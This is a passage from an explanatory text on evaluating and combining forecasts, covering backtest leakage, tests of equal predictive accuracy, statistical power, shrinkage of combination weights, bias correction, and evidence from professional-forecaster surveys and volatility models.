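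The component models, their weights and the evaluation each need separate data. Suppose the shop fits two regression models to 40 months of demand. The large model has ten coefficients and an error variance of 100. The small one has one coefficient and a higher error variance, 110, because it leaves something out. Their MSEs will be about 75 and 107 on the fitting data, but about 125 and 113 on new data, because the large model has fitted more of the noise. Inverse-MSE weighting therefore gives the large model 59% of the weight if the MSEs come from the fitting data and 47% if they come from new data. The shop should estimate the weights from each model's forecasts for months outside its fitting data, then evaluate the combination on months after those.

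The forecast horizon also limits which past forecasts can be used to set the weights. If the shop forecasts twelve months ahead, the weights it uses in January 2020 can depend only on forecasts made by January 2019, because the outcomes of later forecasts are not yet known.

Leakage means that information from after the forecast date gets into the backtest. Some of its forms are easy to miss:

- Smoothing or normalising a whole series before splitting it lets later values affect earlier ones.
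- A daily model that uses statistics for the whole day cannot run until midnight, so it is no use to staff who need the forecast by five o'clock.
- Choosing features, thresholds or regions according to test results inflates the reported skill, even if nobody fitted a model to the test data. *Can we create a 'race to the top' for weather forecasts* (2026), a proposal for judging forecasts for small farmers, warns that this has also happened with cross-validation, where each part of the record takes a turn as test data.
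- A language model may have met the outcome in its training data, or may find it through a search engine that ignores the cut-off date, as *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) shows.

Two designs avoid leakage altogether, and *fev-bench* (2025), a benchmark for time-series forecasting, describes their drawbacks. Organisers can withhold the test data, but they then have to limit the number of submissions, and researchers cannot see which series their methods got wrong. Forecasters can instead submit forecasts before the outcomes exist, but the results take months.

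### Real-time data and missing forecasters

Splitting the data by date does not keep later information out of the test if statistical agencies have since revised the figures. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, recommends rebuilding historical data exactly as they stood at each date. A test of a combination needs this for both the inputs to each model and the past outcomes used to set the weights. A gain measured on revised figures can disappear when the forecasts use only the figures available at the time. The tester must also decide which release counts as the outcome and allow for its delay, which can be months for settled electricity figures.

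The tester also needs a rule for missing forecasts. If three forecasters say 100, 120 and 140, the simple average is 120. If the third skips a round, the average falls to 110, although nobody has changed their forecast. The tester can rescale the weights of the remaining forecasters, or fill the gap using the missing forecaster's usual distance from the others' average. If the third forecaster has always been 30 above that average, the filled-in forecast is 140, which keeps the overall average at 120 but is invented. Neither method is always right, but choosing between them after seeing the results gives the tester another way to find a gain by chance.

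All methods should be scored on the same dates. Otherwise, a forecaster who skips the difficult periods will look better than one who answers every time.

### When a few quarters decide the result

Suppose a tester has 40 quarterly forecasts, 36 from calm quarters and 4 from turbulent ones. The simple average has an MSE of 1 in calm quarters and 25 in turbulent ones, while a weighted combination has 0.9 and 30. The weighted combination's MSE is 10% lower in calm quarters, but the four turbulent quarters account for 74% of the simple average's total squared error, and the weighted combination's larger errors there make it worse overall.

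The table shows how the result depends on the measure. In the last two rows, both methods forecast a normal distribution with the correct variance for each kind of quarter. The logarithmic score, a proper score, is the logarithm of the probability density that a forecast gave to the outcome, so higher is better. For every other measure, lower is better.

| Measure | Simple average | Weighted combination | Better method |
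|---|---|---|---|
| MSE, all quarters | 3.40 | 3.81 | Simple average |
| MSE, calm quarters | 1.00 | 0.90 | Weighted |
| MSE, turbulent quarters | 25 | 30 | Simple average |
| Squared error divided by the normal variance for that kind of quarter | 1.00 | 0.93 | Weighted |
| CRPS | 0.790 | 0.791 | Tie |
| Logarithmic score | −1.58 | −1.54 | Weighted |

Scaling gives every quarter a similar influence, but it understates the harm from large errors. If one bad forecast in a crisis could bankrupt the shop, plain MSE is closer to what matters to the shop. The scale must also adapt to each quarter using only information available at the time, and the usual scaled errors don't do this. The common mean absolute scaled error divides every error by the average error of the no-change forecast in the fitting data. This makes different series comparable, but the divisor is the same in calm and turbulent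 quarters. Dividing by a benchmark's error in the same period adapts to each period, but it can produce enormous values when the benchmark is nearly right. Measuring errors in logarithms reduces the influence of volatile periods, so it also reduces the penalty for failing to forecast them.

Reporting results by period is more transparent, but it leaves only four turbulent quarters, too few to tell a real weakness from bad luck. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) discusses the temptation to judge forecasts only on extreme outcomes. If the shop looked only at months when demand exceeded 150, someone who always forecast 160 would look like an expert. Splitting the periods by something known in advance, such as last quarter's volatility, avoids this problem.

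Proper scores for distributions reward a forecaster for anticipating that a quarter would be uncertain, which point forecasts cannot show. But a single score doesn't show whether the gain came from a better centre or a better width. Different proper scores can also give conflicting results, as in the last two rows, because the CRPS is in the units of the outcome and so still gives more influence to volatile quarters.

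### Tests of equal accuracy

Diebold and Mariano proposed the standard test in 1995. It uses the loss difference in each period, d, which is one method's loss minus the other's. With P forecasts, the statistic is

DM = √P × (average of d) / σ̂,

where σ̂² estimates the long-run variance of d, which includes the covariances between periods. If the methods have equal expected loss, the statistic approximately follows a standard normal distribution in large samples, so a value beyond ±1.96 counts as significant at the 5% level. *ForeComp* (2026), a software package for such tests, lists the conditions, including that d has stable statistical properties over time and a long-run variance above zero.

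In the airline forecasts for 1953, for example, the squared error of Box-Jenkins exceeded that of the simple average by a mean of 37.7 per month, with a standard deviation of 58.4. Ignoring serial correlation, the test statistic is 2.24, which looks significant. A standard small-sample correction reduces it to 2.14, just below the threshold of 2.20 for twelve observations. The differences also have a correlation of about 0.53 from one month to the next, and a common adjustment for one month of serial correlation lowers the statistic to 1.73. A 20% reduction in MSE over one year could therefore easily be chance.

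Coroneo and Iacone (2024), in *Testing for equal predictive accuracy with strong dependence*, found that when serial correlation passes a certain threshold, the test has no power to detect a real difference and wrongly rejects equal accuracy. Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017), in *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples*, found that for forecasts several periods ahead, the estimated variance is often negative in small samples, which makes the statistic impossible to calculate.

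The test can also mislead when the score depends on rare events. The usual score for interval forecasts rewards narrow intervals and penalises misses, which are outcomes that fall outside the interval. Until a miss occurs, the narrower interval always scores better, even if it is much too narrow. *Comparing tail forecasts* (2026) argues that the effective sample size is then the number of misses. In its simulation of 250 periods, with intervals meant to miss 1% of outcomes, the test favoured the narrower interval in 12% of samples.

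Testing is also harder when one method is a special case of the other, as when a simple average is compared with estimated weights. If the extra flexibility doesn't help, the two forecasts become identical as the record grows, and the variance of d shrinks towards zero. *A Novel Approach to Predictive Accuracy Testing in Nested Environments* (Pitarakis, 2020) offers a test that avoids this problem and allows the error variance to change. *Predictive Ability Tests with Possibly Overlapping Models* (Corradi, Fosten and Gutknecht, 2024) adds a small random disturbance to the numerator and denominator of the DM statistic.

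### Better on average, or better now

Giacomini and White (2003), in *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability*, argue that a forecaster needs to know which method will do better next, given what is known today. Their test checks whether information available on the forecast date can predict the difference between the two methods' losses. It compares whole methods, including how the forecaster estimates the parameters and from how much data, because a good model with badly estimated parameters can forecast poorly.

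In the earlier example with two regimes, forecaster A had an MSE of 1 in calm periods and 9 in turbulent ones, while B always had 4. If five periods in eight were calm, both would have an average MSE of 4, so there would be no difference in average MSE for the Diebold-Mariano test to detect. A conditional test that uses the regime could detect that A is much better in calm periods and B in turbulent ones, which would be a reason to let the weights vary.

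Zhu and Timmermann (2020), in *Can Two Forecasts Have the Same Conditional Expected Accuracy?*, object that the hypothesis being tested is hardly ever true. For forecasts f₁ and f₂ and outcome y, the difference in squared errors is

(y − f₁)² − (y − f₂)² = (f₂ − f₁)(2y − f₁ − f₂).

Given today's information, two forecasts have the same expected squared error only if they are identical or their simple average equals the expected outcome. If their conditional accuracy were equal in every period, the simple average would therefore be the best possible forecast whenever the two differed. Zhu and Timmermann conclude that rejecting the hypothesis of equal conditional accuracy is little help in choosing between the methods.

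They also checked how often the tests give false positives for a difference in average accuracy. They simulated two forecasts with equal expected loss, one of them the mean of the last three observations, and used 100 forecasts and a 5% significance level. Their alternative is to divide the record into blocks and apply a t-test to the blocks' average loss differences.

| Skewness of the noise | Original Giacomini-White statistic | Diebold-Mariano | Two-block t-test |
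|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 9% | 9% | 5% |
| Strong | 26% | 20% | 6% |
| Extreme | 53% | 46% | 12% |

The block test controls false alarms better, but it will miss most real gains. With only two blocks, the t-statistic must exceed 12.7 to be significant. More blocks would lower this threshold, but each would be shorter and more closely related to its neighbours.

To compare more than two methods, Hansen, Lunde and Nason (2011), in *The Model Confidence Set*, construct a set that contains the best method with a chosen level of confidence. The procedure starts with all the methods and tests whether they are equally good. If the test rejects this, an elimination rule removes one method and the procedure tests the rest again, until the test no longer rejects. When the data are uninformative, many methods remain, so the simple average's presence in a large set doesn't show that it is as good as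 the others.

| Procedure | What it compares |
|---|---|
| Diebold-Mariano | Average loss of two sets of forecasts |
| Giacomini-White | Expected loss of two forecasting methods, given what is known on the forecast date |
| Model confidence set | Average loss of many methods, to find which could be the best |

### How many forecasts a test needs

The power of a test is its chance of detecting a real gain. Suppose the true average gain in loss is 0.05 and the loss differences are independent, with a standard deviation of 0.5. For 80% power at the 5% level, the number of forecasts must be about

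((1.96 + 0.84) × 0.5 / 0.05)² = 28² = 784.

This is 196 years of quarterly data or 65 years of monthly data. A gain half as large would need four times as many forecasts. If the differences had a serial correlation of 0.3 between neighbouring periods, fading steadily at longer gaps, the original gain would need about 1,460 forecasts.

With 100 forecasts, the power is only 17%, and an observed gain must be at least 0.098 to be significant, which is almost twice the true gain. Significant gains published from short records will therefore tend to be exaggerated.

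For the earlier pair of forecasts, with error variances of 16 and 25 and a correlation of 0.5, estimated weights are more accurate on average than equal weights once about 15 past periods are available. If the errors are normal, a test needs about 480 forecasts, or 120 years of quarterly data, to detect the gain from even the true optimal weights with 80% power. Forecasters who waited for a significant result would therefore use the worse method for decades, though adopting every apparent gain would often be a mistake.

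Even daily data can provide too few observations to detect a difference in accuracy. *A Methodologically Rigorous Benchmark of Linear Regression, RNN, and LSTM* (2026) compared ensembles of neural networks with a no-change forecast of the S&P 500 share index over 966 trading days. The no-change forecast had the lower squared error, but the test statistics for the differences were only 1.35 and 1.15. The paper concludes that the test period was too short to tell the methods apart, not that they were equally accurate. If the larger of the two differences were the true one, detecting it with 80% power would take about 4,200 trading days, or more than 16 years.

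### Why the usual test misses better weights

In *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, Frazier, Covey and colleagues (2023) argue that the usual test is particularly bad at comparing two combinations of the same forecasts. Most researchers build combinations in two steps, first fitting each model separately and then estimating the weights while keeping the models fixed.

Expected loss is a U-shaped function of the weight and flat at the bottom, so a small error in the estimated weight hardly changes it. If the typical error in the weight shrinks in proportion to 1/√T as the number of periods T grows, its effect on the loss shrinks in proportion to 1/T. With 10,000 periods, those factors are 0.01 and 0.0001. The noise in the average loss shrinks only in proportion to 1/√T. The effect of estimation errors in the models themselves also shrinks at this slower rate, because the first step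 fits each model's parameters for that model alone, not for the combination.

The variability that estimating the weights adds to the average loss thus shrinks faster than 1/√T. When the estimated weights are close to the competing fixed weights, the average loss difference also shrinks too fast for the usual normal approximation to work. Frazier and colleagues prove that the usual test reliably detects the difference in large samples only if the gap between the two sets of weights shrinks more slowly than T^(−1/4). Ignoring constants, T^(−1/4) is 0.32 for 100 periods and 0.18 for 1,000.

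One simulation study used Smith and Wallis's design, in which one model forecasts from the series' last value and the other from the value before it. The study used half of each sample for estimation and half for evaluation. The test's null hypothesis was that equal weights were no worse. When the best weight on one model was 0.25, the test rejected this hypothesis in fewer than half of the simulated samples at every sample size below 1,000. When equal weights were best, the test almost never rejected the hypothesis, although a 5% test should do so in about one case in twenty.

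They then calculated new critical values by simulating the statistic's actual distribution. The table shows how often each test detected that equal weights were slightly worse than the best weights under squared error.

| Total observations | Usual test | Test with new critical values |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.2% | 15.4% |
| 2,000 | 1.1% | 30.4% |
| 5,000 | 1.0% | 65.5% |

The new test is clearly better, but the gain it detects here is too small for most forecasters to mind missing. Bates and Granger's formula gives a best weight of about 0.42 for this simulated series, and using it instead of equal weights lowers the MSE by about 0.2%.

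The other remedy is to estimate the models' parameters and the weights in one step, so that the models complement each other. Frazier and colleagues prove that in large samples this beats both equal weights and weights estimated in two steps, except in special cases where the two approaches coincide. They tested the method on daily returns of the S&P 500, combining two models of changing volatility. They fitted everything to 3,783 trading days from 1990 to 2004 and evaluated the forecasts on 3,772 days from 2005 to 2019.

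| Combination | Average logarithmic score |
|---|---|
| Equal weights, two steps | 3.3481 |
| Estimated weights, two steps | 3.3459 |
| Everything estimated in one step | 3.3596 |

The paper describes these as scores on the fitting data. But weights chosen to maximise the score on those data could not have scored below equal weights there, so the figures presumably come from the later period. Tests on the later period gave a p-value of 0.83 for the hypothesis that equal weights were no worse than two-step weights, and 0.00006 for the hypothesis that they were no worse than the one-step combination. The gain is modest, with the one-step combination giving about 1.2% more probability density to the returns that occurred, on a typical day.

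Frazier and colleagues overstate their case when they attribute the puzzle entirely to two-step estimation. Nobody can re-estimate a survey forecaster or the shop's manager, and even with models, fitting everything jointly means estimating many parameters from what may be a short record. Low power also explains only why researchers fail to find significant gains, not why the simple average had the lower error on new data in about half of Elliott and Liao's survey groups. Small potential gains and the error from estimating the weights are more convincing reasons for that result.

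### Artificial data fitted to the real record

When a predicted gain doesn't appear, the theorem's conditions may have failed, the record may have been too short or the code may have been wrong. A semi-synthetic check can help separate these explanations. The tester fits a model to the real forecast errors, uses it to generate thousands of artificial records of the same length, and runs the same backtest on each.

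The artificial data should at first satisfy all the theorem's conditions. If the known optimal weights don't produce the predicted gain on average, the code is wrong. The tester then adds the violations seen in the real record one at a time. The table shows the effect for the pair of forecasts with error variances of 16 and 25. Its values are calculated from formulas, and a simulation should approximately reproduce them. Each row includes the changes from the rows above.

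| Change to the artificial data | MSE of simple average | MSE of weighted combination | Weighted combination compared with simple average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None: known optimal weights | 15.25 | 14.29 | 6% better |
| Weights estimated from 40 quarters | 15.25 | 14.64 | 4% better |
| Both forecasters have a bias of 2 | 19.25 | 18.64 | 3% better |
| The forecasters' error variances swap after the weights are set | 19.25 | 22.50 | 17% worse |

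In this case, estimation error and bias reduce the gain, but only the swap reverses it. The effect of each change depends on the order in which they are introduced, so the tester should also introduce each one alone. Without the bias, the swap would make the weighted combination 21% worse.

Even when every condition holds, the simple average would beat the known optimal weights by luck in about one in five artificial records of 40 quarters. A narrow win for the simple average on a real record is therefore weak evidence that any condition failed.

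The check is only as reliable as the fitted model. If the estimated correlation from 40 quarters is 0.8, the true value could be 0.65 or 0.89, so the tester should repeat the check across that range. More seriously, a tester can introduce only those violations of the theorem's assumptions that someone has thought of. This may be why the methods ranked differently in Costantini and colleagues' artificial economies than in the US data.

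## Evidence from economic and financial records

Economists test combination rules on archives of forecasts that people made at the time and on backtests of fitted models. The archives include the US Survey of Professional Forecasters and a similar survey that the European Central Bank (ECB) has run since 1999. Archived forecasts can't have used later data, but researchers can't find out what a forecaster who skipped a round would have answered. A backtest has no gaps but needs real-time data. Profumo (2018) used such data in *The Accuracy of the Survey of Professional Forecasters for the Euro Area* to build benchmark models for comparison with the ECB's survey.

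Economic and financial records are both short. The ECB's Survey of Professional Forecasters had produced about 100 quarterly rounds by 2025, and researchers use many of those to estimate weights, which leaves fewer for testing. Adding forecasters doesn't add quarters, and a recession surprises all the forecasters at once. Adding countries is of limited help for the same reason. If one method's advantage over another has a correlation of 0.5 between any two countries, seven countries provide as much information about that advantage as 1.75 uncorrelated ones.

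With 40 independent quarters, a test has an 80% chance of detecting a gain only if the gain is at least 0.44 times the standard deviation of the quarterly loss differences. That can be enough data to identify a method that fails badly, or to confirm one that wins by a wide margin in most quarters, but it is rarely enough to rank methods that differ by a few per cent. A single crisis can also reverse the ranking.

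### Output growth in seven countries

Stock and Watson used quarterly data from 1959 to 1999, with up to 73 predictors per country. They made a separate forecast of output growth from each predictor and combined these forecasts in several ways, including the mean, the median, and weights based on each forecast's recent accuracy. Their benchmark was an autoregression.

Forecasts from single predictors were unstable over time and across countries, and on average worse than the autoregression. Combinations of the same forecasts often beat the autoregression. This is possible when the forecasts' errors partly cancel. Suppose the autoregression has an MSE of 10, and each of 30 predictors gives a forecast with an MSE of 11. If the errors of any two forecasts have a correlation of 0.8, the simple average of the 30 forecasts has an MSE of 8.9.

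The most successful combinations, such as the mean, had weights that depended least on recent performance. Weighting by recent accuracy therefore did not reliably improve on the simple average, as one would expect if predictors seldom stay accurate for long. The finding covers four decades and seven economies, so it is hard to dismiss as a quirk of one dataset. But the economies experienced the same oil shocks, and 41 years contain at most 41 separate one-year growth rates per country.

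Aiolfi and colleagues found that the simple average of survey forecasts beat the best model-based forecasts for most of the macroeconomic variables and horizons they studied. Averaging the survey and model forecasts together improved accuracy further in some cases.

Adaptive weights sometimes forecast better than a simple average. *From Many Models, One* forecasts quarterly US GDP growth from 33 monthly and daily indicators, using ensembles of echo state networks, which are neural networks with random internal connections. Following the current leader and a version of exponential weights that tunes its own learning rate both had substantially lower MSEs than the simple average and weights based on rolling MSEs. The largest reported reduction in MSE, 54%, is relative to a forecast that always equals the past average growth rate, so it overstates the gain from the weights alone.

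The pool of forecasts may explain the difference from Stock and Watson's result. The networks differ in their random connections and a few settings, and a network with a lucky draw keeps its advantage. This is close to the regret theorem's assumption for following the leader, that one component has a permanently lower expected loss. A single economic indicator, by contrast, can lose its predictive value when the economy changes.

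### The European Central Bank's survey

In *Combining expert forecasts*, Genre, Kenny and colleagues (2013) tested whether other ways of combining the forecasts in the ECB's survey could beat the simple average, which the bank has normally used to summarise them. They tried trimmed means, weights based on past performance, least-squares estimates of the optimal weights, Bayesian shrinkage, and principal components, which replace many similar forecasts with a few common patterns. For GDP growth and unemployment, only a few methods beat the simple average on new data. The evidence of improvement was stronger for inflation.

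Having tried so many methods, they applied the reality check, a test that the econometrician Halbert White designed for this situation. It works as follows:

1. Calculate each method's average gain over the simple average, and note the largest.
2. Shift every method's gains so that they average zero, as if no method had any real advantage.
3. Draw blocks of quarters from the shifted record at random, many times, and note the largest average gain each time.
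4. Count how often these chance winners do at least as well as the real one.

The check is much stricter than testing the best-performing method alone. If 20 useless methods have independent average gains with a standard deviation of 2%, the largest gain will average about 3.7%. After applying the check, Genre and colleagues cautioned against assuming that the improvements would persist.

Kenny, Genre and colleagues (2010) drew a firmer conclusion in an earlier version of the study, *Combining the forecasts in the ECB survey of professional forecasters*. They reported that the improvement for inflation appeared significant even after they controlled for the number of methods. Their main comparison covered only 19 quarters, from the first quarter of 2004 to the third quarter of 2008. Over that period the simple average consistently forecast inflation too low, and the other methods did better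 partly because they were less biased. The forecasters' relative accuracy was also more persistent for inflation than for GDP.

That bias did not last. Inflation tended to be above the survey's forecasts in the first decade, below them in the second, and far above them from 2020 to 2022. Any method that had learned by 2008 to favour the higher forecasts would have favoured the wrong ones for much of the following decade.

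For GDP growth, the gains before the crisis were small, and following the forecaster with the best recent record made one-year-ahead forecasts clearly worse. No combination anticipated the timing or depth of the collapse in output in 2008 and 2009. Estimated optimal weights did slightly better than the simple average for the second and third quarters of 2009. These weights can be negative, so the combined forecast can fall outside the range of the individual forecasts, which helped when every forecaster was too optimistic. However, two quarters in one recession are only anecdotal evidence that this property is useful.

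### Forecasters who enter and leave

Estimating weights by regression requires a complete panel of forecasts, which surveys do not produce. The US survey's unemployment forecasts from 1968 to 2025 cover 227 quarters and 462 forecasters, most of whom took part in a small fraction of those quarters. To estimate optimal weights for unemployment forecasts between 2000 and 2019, Liu and Vasnev kept the six people who had answered at least 70 of the 80 surveys. Even these six rarely all answered in the same quarter, so Liu and Vasnev filled the gaps with each person's previous forecasts.

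Capistrán and Timmermann (2009), in *Forecast Combination With Entry and Exit of Experts*, found in simulations and on a range of macroeconomic variables that this turnover can greatly affect how well the usual methods perform in real time. One of the two remedies they studied fills in the missing forecasts with an expectation-maximisation algorithm, which alternates between estimating the relationships among forecasters and using them to re-estimate the gaps, until the values settle. Standard methods can then use the completed panel, though some of its entries are estimates rather than actual forecasts.

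The other remedy leaves the individual weights alone. It regresses past outcomes on the simple average of whoever answered, and uses the result to adjust the new average:

forecast = a + b × (simple average).

The adjusted average needs only two estimates, a and b, however many forecasters there are. Full optimal weights for 40 forecasters need an error covariance matrix with 820 different entries. Capistrán and Timmermann found that the adjusted average worked well in practice. It corrects a bias that the whole panel shares, but such a bias can reverse, as the ECB's inflation record shows.

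Lee and Lee (2025), in *How to Summarize the Survey of Professional Forecasters?*, replace each missing forecast with the average of the forecasts submitted that quarter. This leaves the simple average unchanged, whereas filling in a value based on the forecaster's usual distance from the others would change it. They then estimate how much to adjust the average for each forecaster's deviation from it. A missing forecaster's deviation is zero, so the method has the drawback of treating absent forecasters as if they agreed with the average.

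### Shrinking weights towards equality

Between equal and fully estimated weights lies a compromise. Suppose ŵ is the estimated weight on the better of two forecasts, and the combination uses

0.5 + k(ŵ − 0.5),

with k between 0 and 1. Setting k to 0 gives the simple average, and setting it to 1 gives the estimated weight. Let g be the distance of the true optimal weight from one half, and v the variance of the estimate. If the estimate is right on average, the expected MSE is lowest at k = g²/(g² + v).

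For the earlier pair of forecasts, with error variances of 16 and 25 and a correlation of 0.5, weights estimated from 15 past periods have the same MSE as the simple average, 15.25. The best k is then one half, which lowers the MSE to 14.77 and achieves about half the potential gain. With 40 periods, the best k is 0.73 and the MSE is 14.55, against 14.64 for the unshrunk weights. A forecaster doesn't know g, so must choose k by judgement or estimate it from the same short record.

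Diebold and Shin (2019), in *Machine Learning for Regularized Survey Forecast Combination*, apply this idea to a large panel. Their "partially egalitarian" version of the LASSO, a regression method that sets some coefficients to exactly zero, drops some forecasters and shrinks the weights of the rest towards equality. On the ECB's survey, the best settings in hindsight dropped most forecasters and averaged the rest. They therefore tried rules that choose a small group by past accuracy and average its forecasts. These rules beat the simple average and the median of the full panel, and did about as well as the forecaster who turned out to be best.

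This resembles the best-subset rule in Elliott and Liao's simulations. The data here are real, but they come from the same brief survey in which Genre and colleagues found few reliable gains.

In a later test, Lee and Lee combined the deviations from the average by ridge regression, which shrinks all the adjustments, by a version of the LASSO, by boosting, which adds the adjustments in many tiny steps, and by ordinary regression with no shrinkage. With the US survey they forecast inflation and unemployment one quarter ahead, and with the ECB's survey they forecast inflation, GDP growth and unemployment four quarters ahead. Each test used 40 quarters, ending in either 2019 or mid-2025.

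Ordinary regression forecast less accurately than the simple average in every case, by a wide margin on the ECB's survey. The shrinkage methods were sometimes more accurate than the simple average, and some of their gains on the US survey were statistically significant. Others had large p-values despite a lower MSE, which Lee and Lee attribute to the small number of test quarters. On the ECB's survey, they report gains for inflation and unemployment, with weaker statistical support.

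Ridge regression did well in the US tests ending in 2019, while the LASSO did better in those ending in 2025. Lee and Lee suggest that before the pandemic many forecasters each held a little extra information, which suits ridge, and that afterwards a few deviated strongly from the average. Their explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the results, and the two test periods share 18 of their 40 quarters. Someone choosing a method at the end of 2019 would reasonably have picked ridge.

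Su, Guo and Zhang (2026), in *Regularized Ensemble Forecasting for Learning Weights from Historical and Current Forecasts*, shrink towards weights based on past accuracy and also use the current forecasts. One version chooses non-negative weights wᵢ that sum to one and minimise

Σ wᵢ²(fᵢ − centre)² + λ Σ (wᵢ − sᵢ)²,

where fᵢ is forecaster i's current forecast, sᵢ is the prior weight, and λ sets the strength of the shrinkage. Suppose three people forecast growth of 1.8%, 2.0% and 3.1%, with equal prior weights. If the centre is their average and λ is 0.5, the weights are 34%, 43% and 23%, and the combined forecast is 2.18% instead of 2.30%.

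The prior weights need only a summary of each person's record, so forecasters don't have to have covered the same periods. Su and colleagues report that the method beat its benchmarks on the US survey, where people enter and leave. Their theorem shows only that, as the number of forecasters grows, the method's expected error approaches the same limit as the simple average's, at the same rate. The rule also gives less weight to an outlier, who may be the first to notice a turning point, unless that person's record is good enough to offset the reduction.

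### Correcting the combination itself

Liu and Vasnev study the errors of the combined forecast rather than its weights. A forecaster can remove any predictable part of those errors. The error equals b + ξ, where b is its expected value given what the forecaster knows and ξ is the surprise. The expected squared error is b² plus the expected square of ξ. Adding b to the forecast removes the first term, so the MSE falls unless b is always zero.

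Their theorem implies that correcting any combination in this way gives the expected outcome given the available information, whichever weights the forecaster started with. With a perfect correction, the choice between equal and optimal weights would therefore not matter. Nobody knows b, however, so Liu and Vasnev use half of the previous error instead.

Let ρ be the correlation between one error and the next, and c the fraction of the previous error that the forecaster adds. For errors that average zero and have a constant variance, the MSE changes by a factor of

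1 + c² − 2cρ.

With c = 0.5, the formula predicts that the correction multiplies the MSE by 1.25 − ρ, so it helps only if ρ is above 0.25. In the 1953 airline forecasts, ρ is about 0.54, which gives a predicted factor of 0.71. The actual factor is 0.69, as the MSE falls from 150 to 103.

Adding half of the previous month's error to the simple average reduced the error in nine of the twelve airline months. In April, after an error of 21 in March, the correction cut the error from 20 to 9.5. In May it made the forecast worse, changing the error from −3 to −13. The combined forecast was too high in every month from June to December, and the correction helped in all seven, partly by compensating for a bias that began in the summer. The factor of one half also suits a correlation that nobody could have calculated until the year was over.

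Liu and Vasnev simulated two forecasters over 120 periods, with each forecaster's error depending on its own previous error. They changed the persistence of the errors halfway through, without giving either version of the correction any information about the change. One version always adds half of the last error, while the other estimates the fraction from the whole past record. The table gives the MSE relative to the uncorrected simple average.

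| Persistence of the two forecasters' errors | Fixed half, whole record | Fixed half, after the change | Estimated fraction, after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.6, then 0.2 and 0.1 | 0.73 | 1.11 | 1.21 |
| 0.2 and 0.1, then 0.8 and 0.6 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| 0.8 and 0.6, then 0.8 and 0.1 | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.68 |

In the first row, a backtest over the whole record would support using the correction, even though it had been making forecasts worse for 60 periods. The estimated fraction does worst there because it still reflects the old regime, and it raised the MSE by 35% in the first twelve periods after the change.

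The test on real forecasts uses the US survey's average forecasts of unemployment, real GDP, industrial production and consumer price inflation, up to the second quarter of 2025. Liu and Vasnev measured errors against the first published figures. They report the root mean squared error (RMSE) relative to that of the uncorrected average, so 0.85 means a mean squared error about 28% lower. Every correction in the table adds half of an error. The last three columns leave out 2020 to 2022.

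| Series | Previous quarter's error, all years | Previous quarter's error | Estimate of that error from the survey | Latest error already published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment | 1.16 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 1.06 |
| Real GDP | 0.90 | 0.85 | 1.05 | 1.10 |
| Industrial production | 0.85 | 0.85 | 1.04 | 1.09 |
| Consumer price inflation | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.02 | 1.15 |

Including the pandemic years, which are 12 of the 226 quarters, changes the correction's result for unemployment from a 14% gain to a 16% loss. Unemployment jumped in 2020, and the correction carried half of the very large forecast error into the next forecast. Liu and Vasnev exclude those years from their main results and when estimating the fraction of the error to carry over. This is reasonable if the aim is to learn about normal times, but a forecaster in 2020 could not have done the same.

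The second problem is timing. Forecasters answer the survey in the middle of a quarter, when they know the first official figure for the previous quarter, and they forecast the next one. The first two columns use the error for the current quarter, which can't be calculated yet because the quarter hasn't ended. Liu and Vasnev tried two substitutes. The third column replaces the missing outcome with the forecasters' own estimate of the current quarter, and the fourth uses the latest error that a forecaster could have calculated at the time.

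With either substitute, adding half of the error makes the GDP forecasts worse. A smaller fraction does less harm, but even the best fraction, chosen with hindsight, leaves the RMSE for GDP almost unchanged. For unemployment, using the forecasters' own estimate still gives a gain of about 5%. After the pandemic, from 2022 to mid-2025, both substitutes reduced the RMSE for inflation by about 10%, but that period covers only 14 quarters and one episode of surprising inflation.

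The survey timetable may explain most of the gain. Suppose each quarter brings a surprise that permanently shifts the level of GDP, and that forecasters handle everything else perfectly. In the second quarter's survey, they know GDP for the first quarter and forecast it for the third, so their error is the sum of the surprises in the second and third quarters. The next survey's error is the sum of those in the third and fourth. Because the two errors share the third quarter's surprise, their correlation is 0.5. Adding half of the earlier error to the next forecast would cut the RMSE to 0.87 of its former value, but forecasters don't know that error in time.

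The actual figures for GDP, industrial production and unemployment are 0.85 or 0.86. Errors two surveys apart would have no surprise in common, and the last column implies a correlation of only about 0.04 for GDP. Liu and Vasnev suggest that departures from fully rational expectations may cause the serial correlation, and other research on such surveys has found such departures. But fully rational forecasters could produce nearly the same table. In practice, forecasters have some information about the current quarter, which complicates this picture because it reveals part of the first surprise before the survey.

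Correction also affects the comparison between equal and estimated weights. For the six regular forecasters of unemployment, with tests starting in 2006, the simple average had an MSE of 0.156 and estimated optimal weights 0.161. Adding half of the previous error lowered these to 0.080 and 0.091. Estimating the weights and the correction together gave 0.083. The corrected optimal weights beat the uncorrected average, which Liu and Vasnev present as partly resolving the forecast combination puzzle. But they still do worse than the corrected average, so the puzzle remains after correction. Because these corrections use the previous quarter's error, a forecaster could not have obtained gains of this size.

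Correcting each forecaster separately before averaging gave an MSE of 0.189, 21% higher than without any correction. Separate correction requires an estimate for every forecaster, whereas correcting the average requires one estimate or none.

### Forecasting volatility

In financial markets, forecasters often predict the variance itself, and the records are far longer. Realised volatility measures how much a price moved during a day by adding up the squared returns over short intervals. The standard forecasting model is the heterogeneous autoregressive (HAR) model, which Fulvio Corsi introduced in 2009. It regresses volatility on the previous day's volatility and on its averages over the past week and month.

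*Forecast combination puzzle in the HAR model* (2021) treats those three predictors as component forecasts, so the regression coefficients are estimates of the optimal weights. For the realised volatility of the Dow Jones Industrial Average, a US share index, a simple average of the three was much more accurate than the regression at every horizon and in different time periods.

With 5 trading days in a week and 22 in a month, the simple average puts 41.5% of its weight on yesterday, 8.2% on each of the four days before, and 1.5% on each of the remaining 17. The three predictors overlap heavily, since yesterday is also part of the week and the month, so a regression has a hard time separating their effects.

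Too few observations can't be the main reason the regression failed, because a daily record has thousands of them. Changing variance is a more likely reason. Suppose volatility is 1 on a calm day and 25 on a crisis day, and forecasts typically miss by half of the true value. The squared errors are then 0.25 and 156, so one crisis day influences the regression as much as 625 calm days. The result comes from a single share index, and it compares the simple average with weights from an ordinary regression, which is at a particular disadvantage on such data because it minimizes squared errors. Weights fitted to proportional errors would be a stronger test of the simple average.

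## Evidence from forecasting competitions

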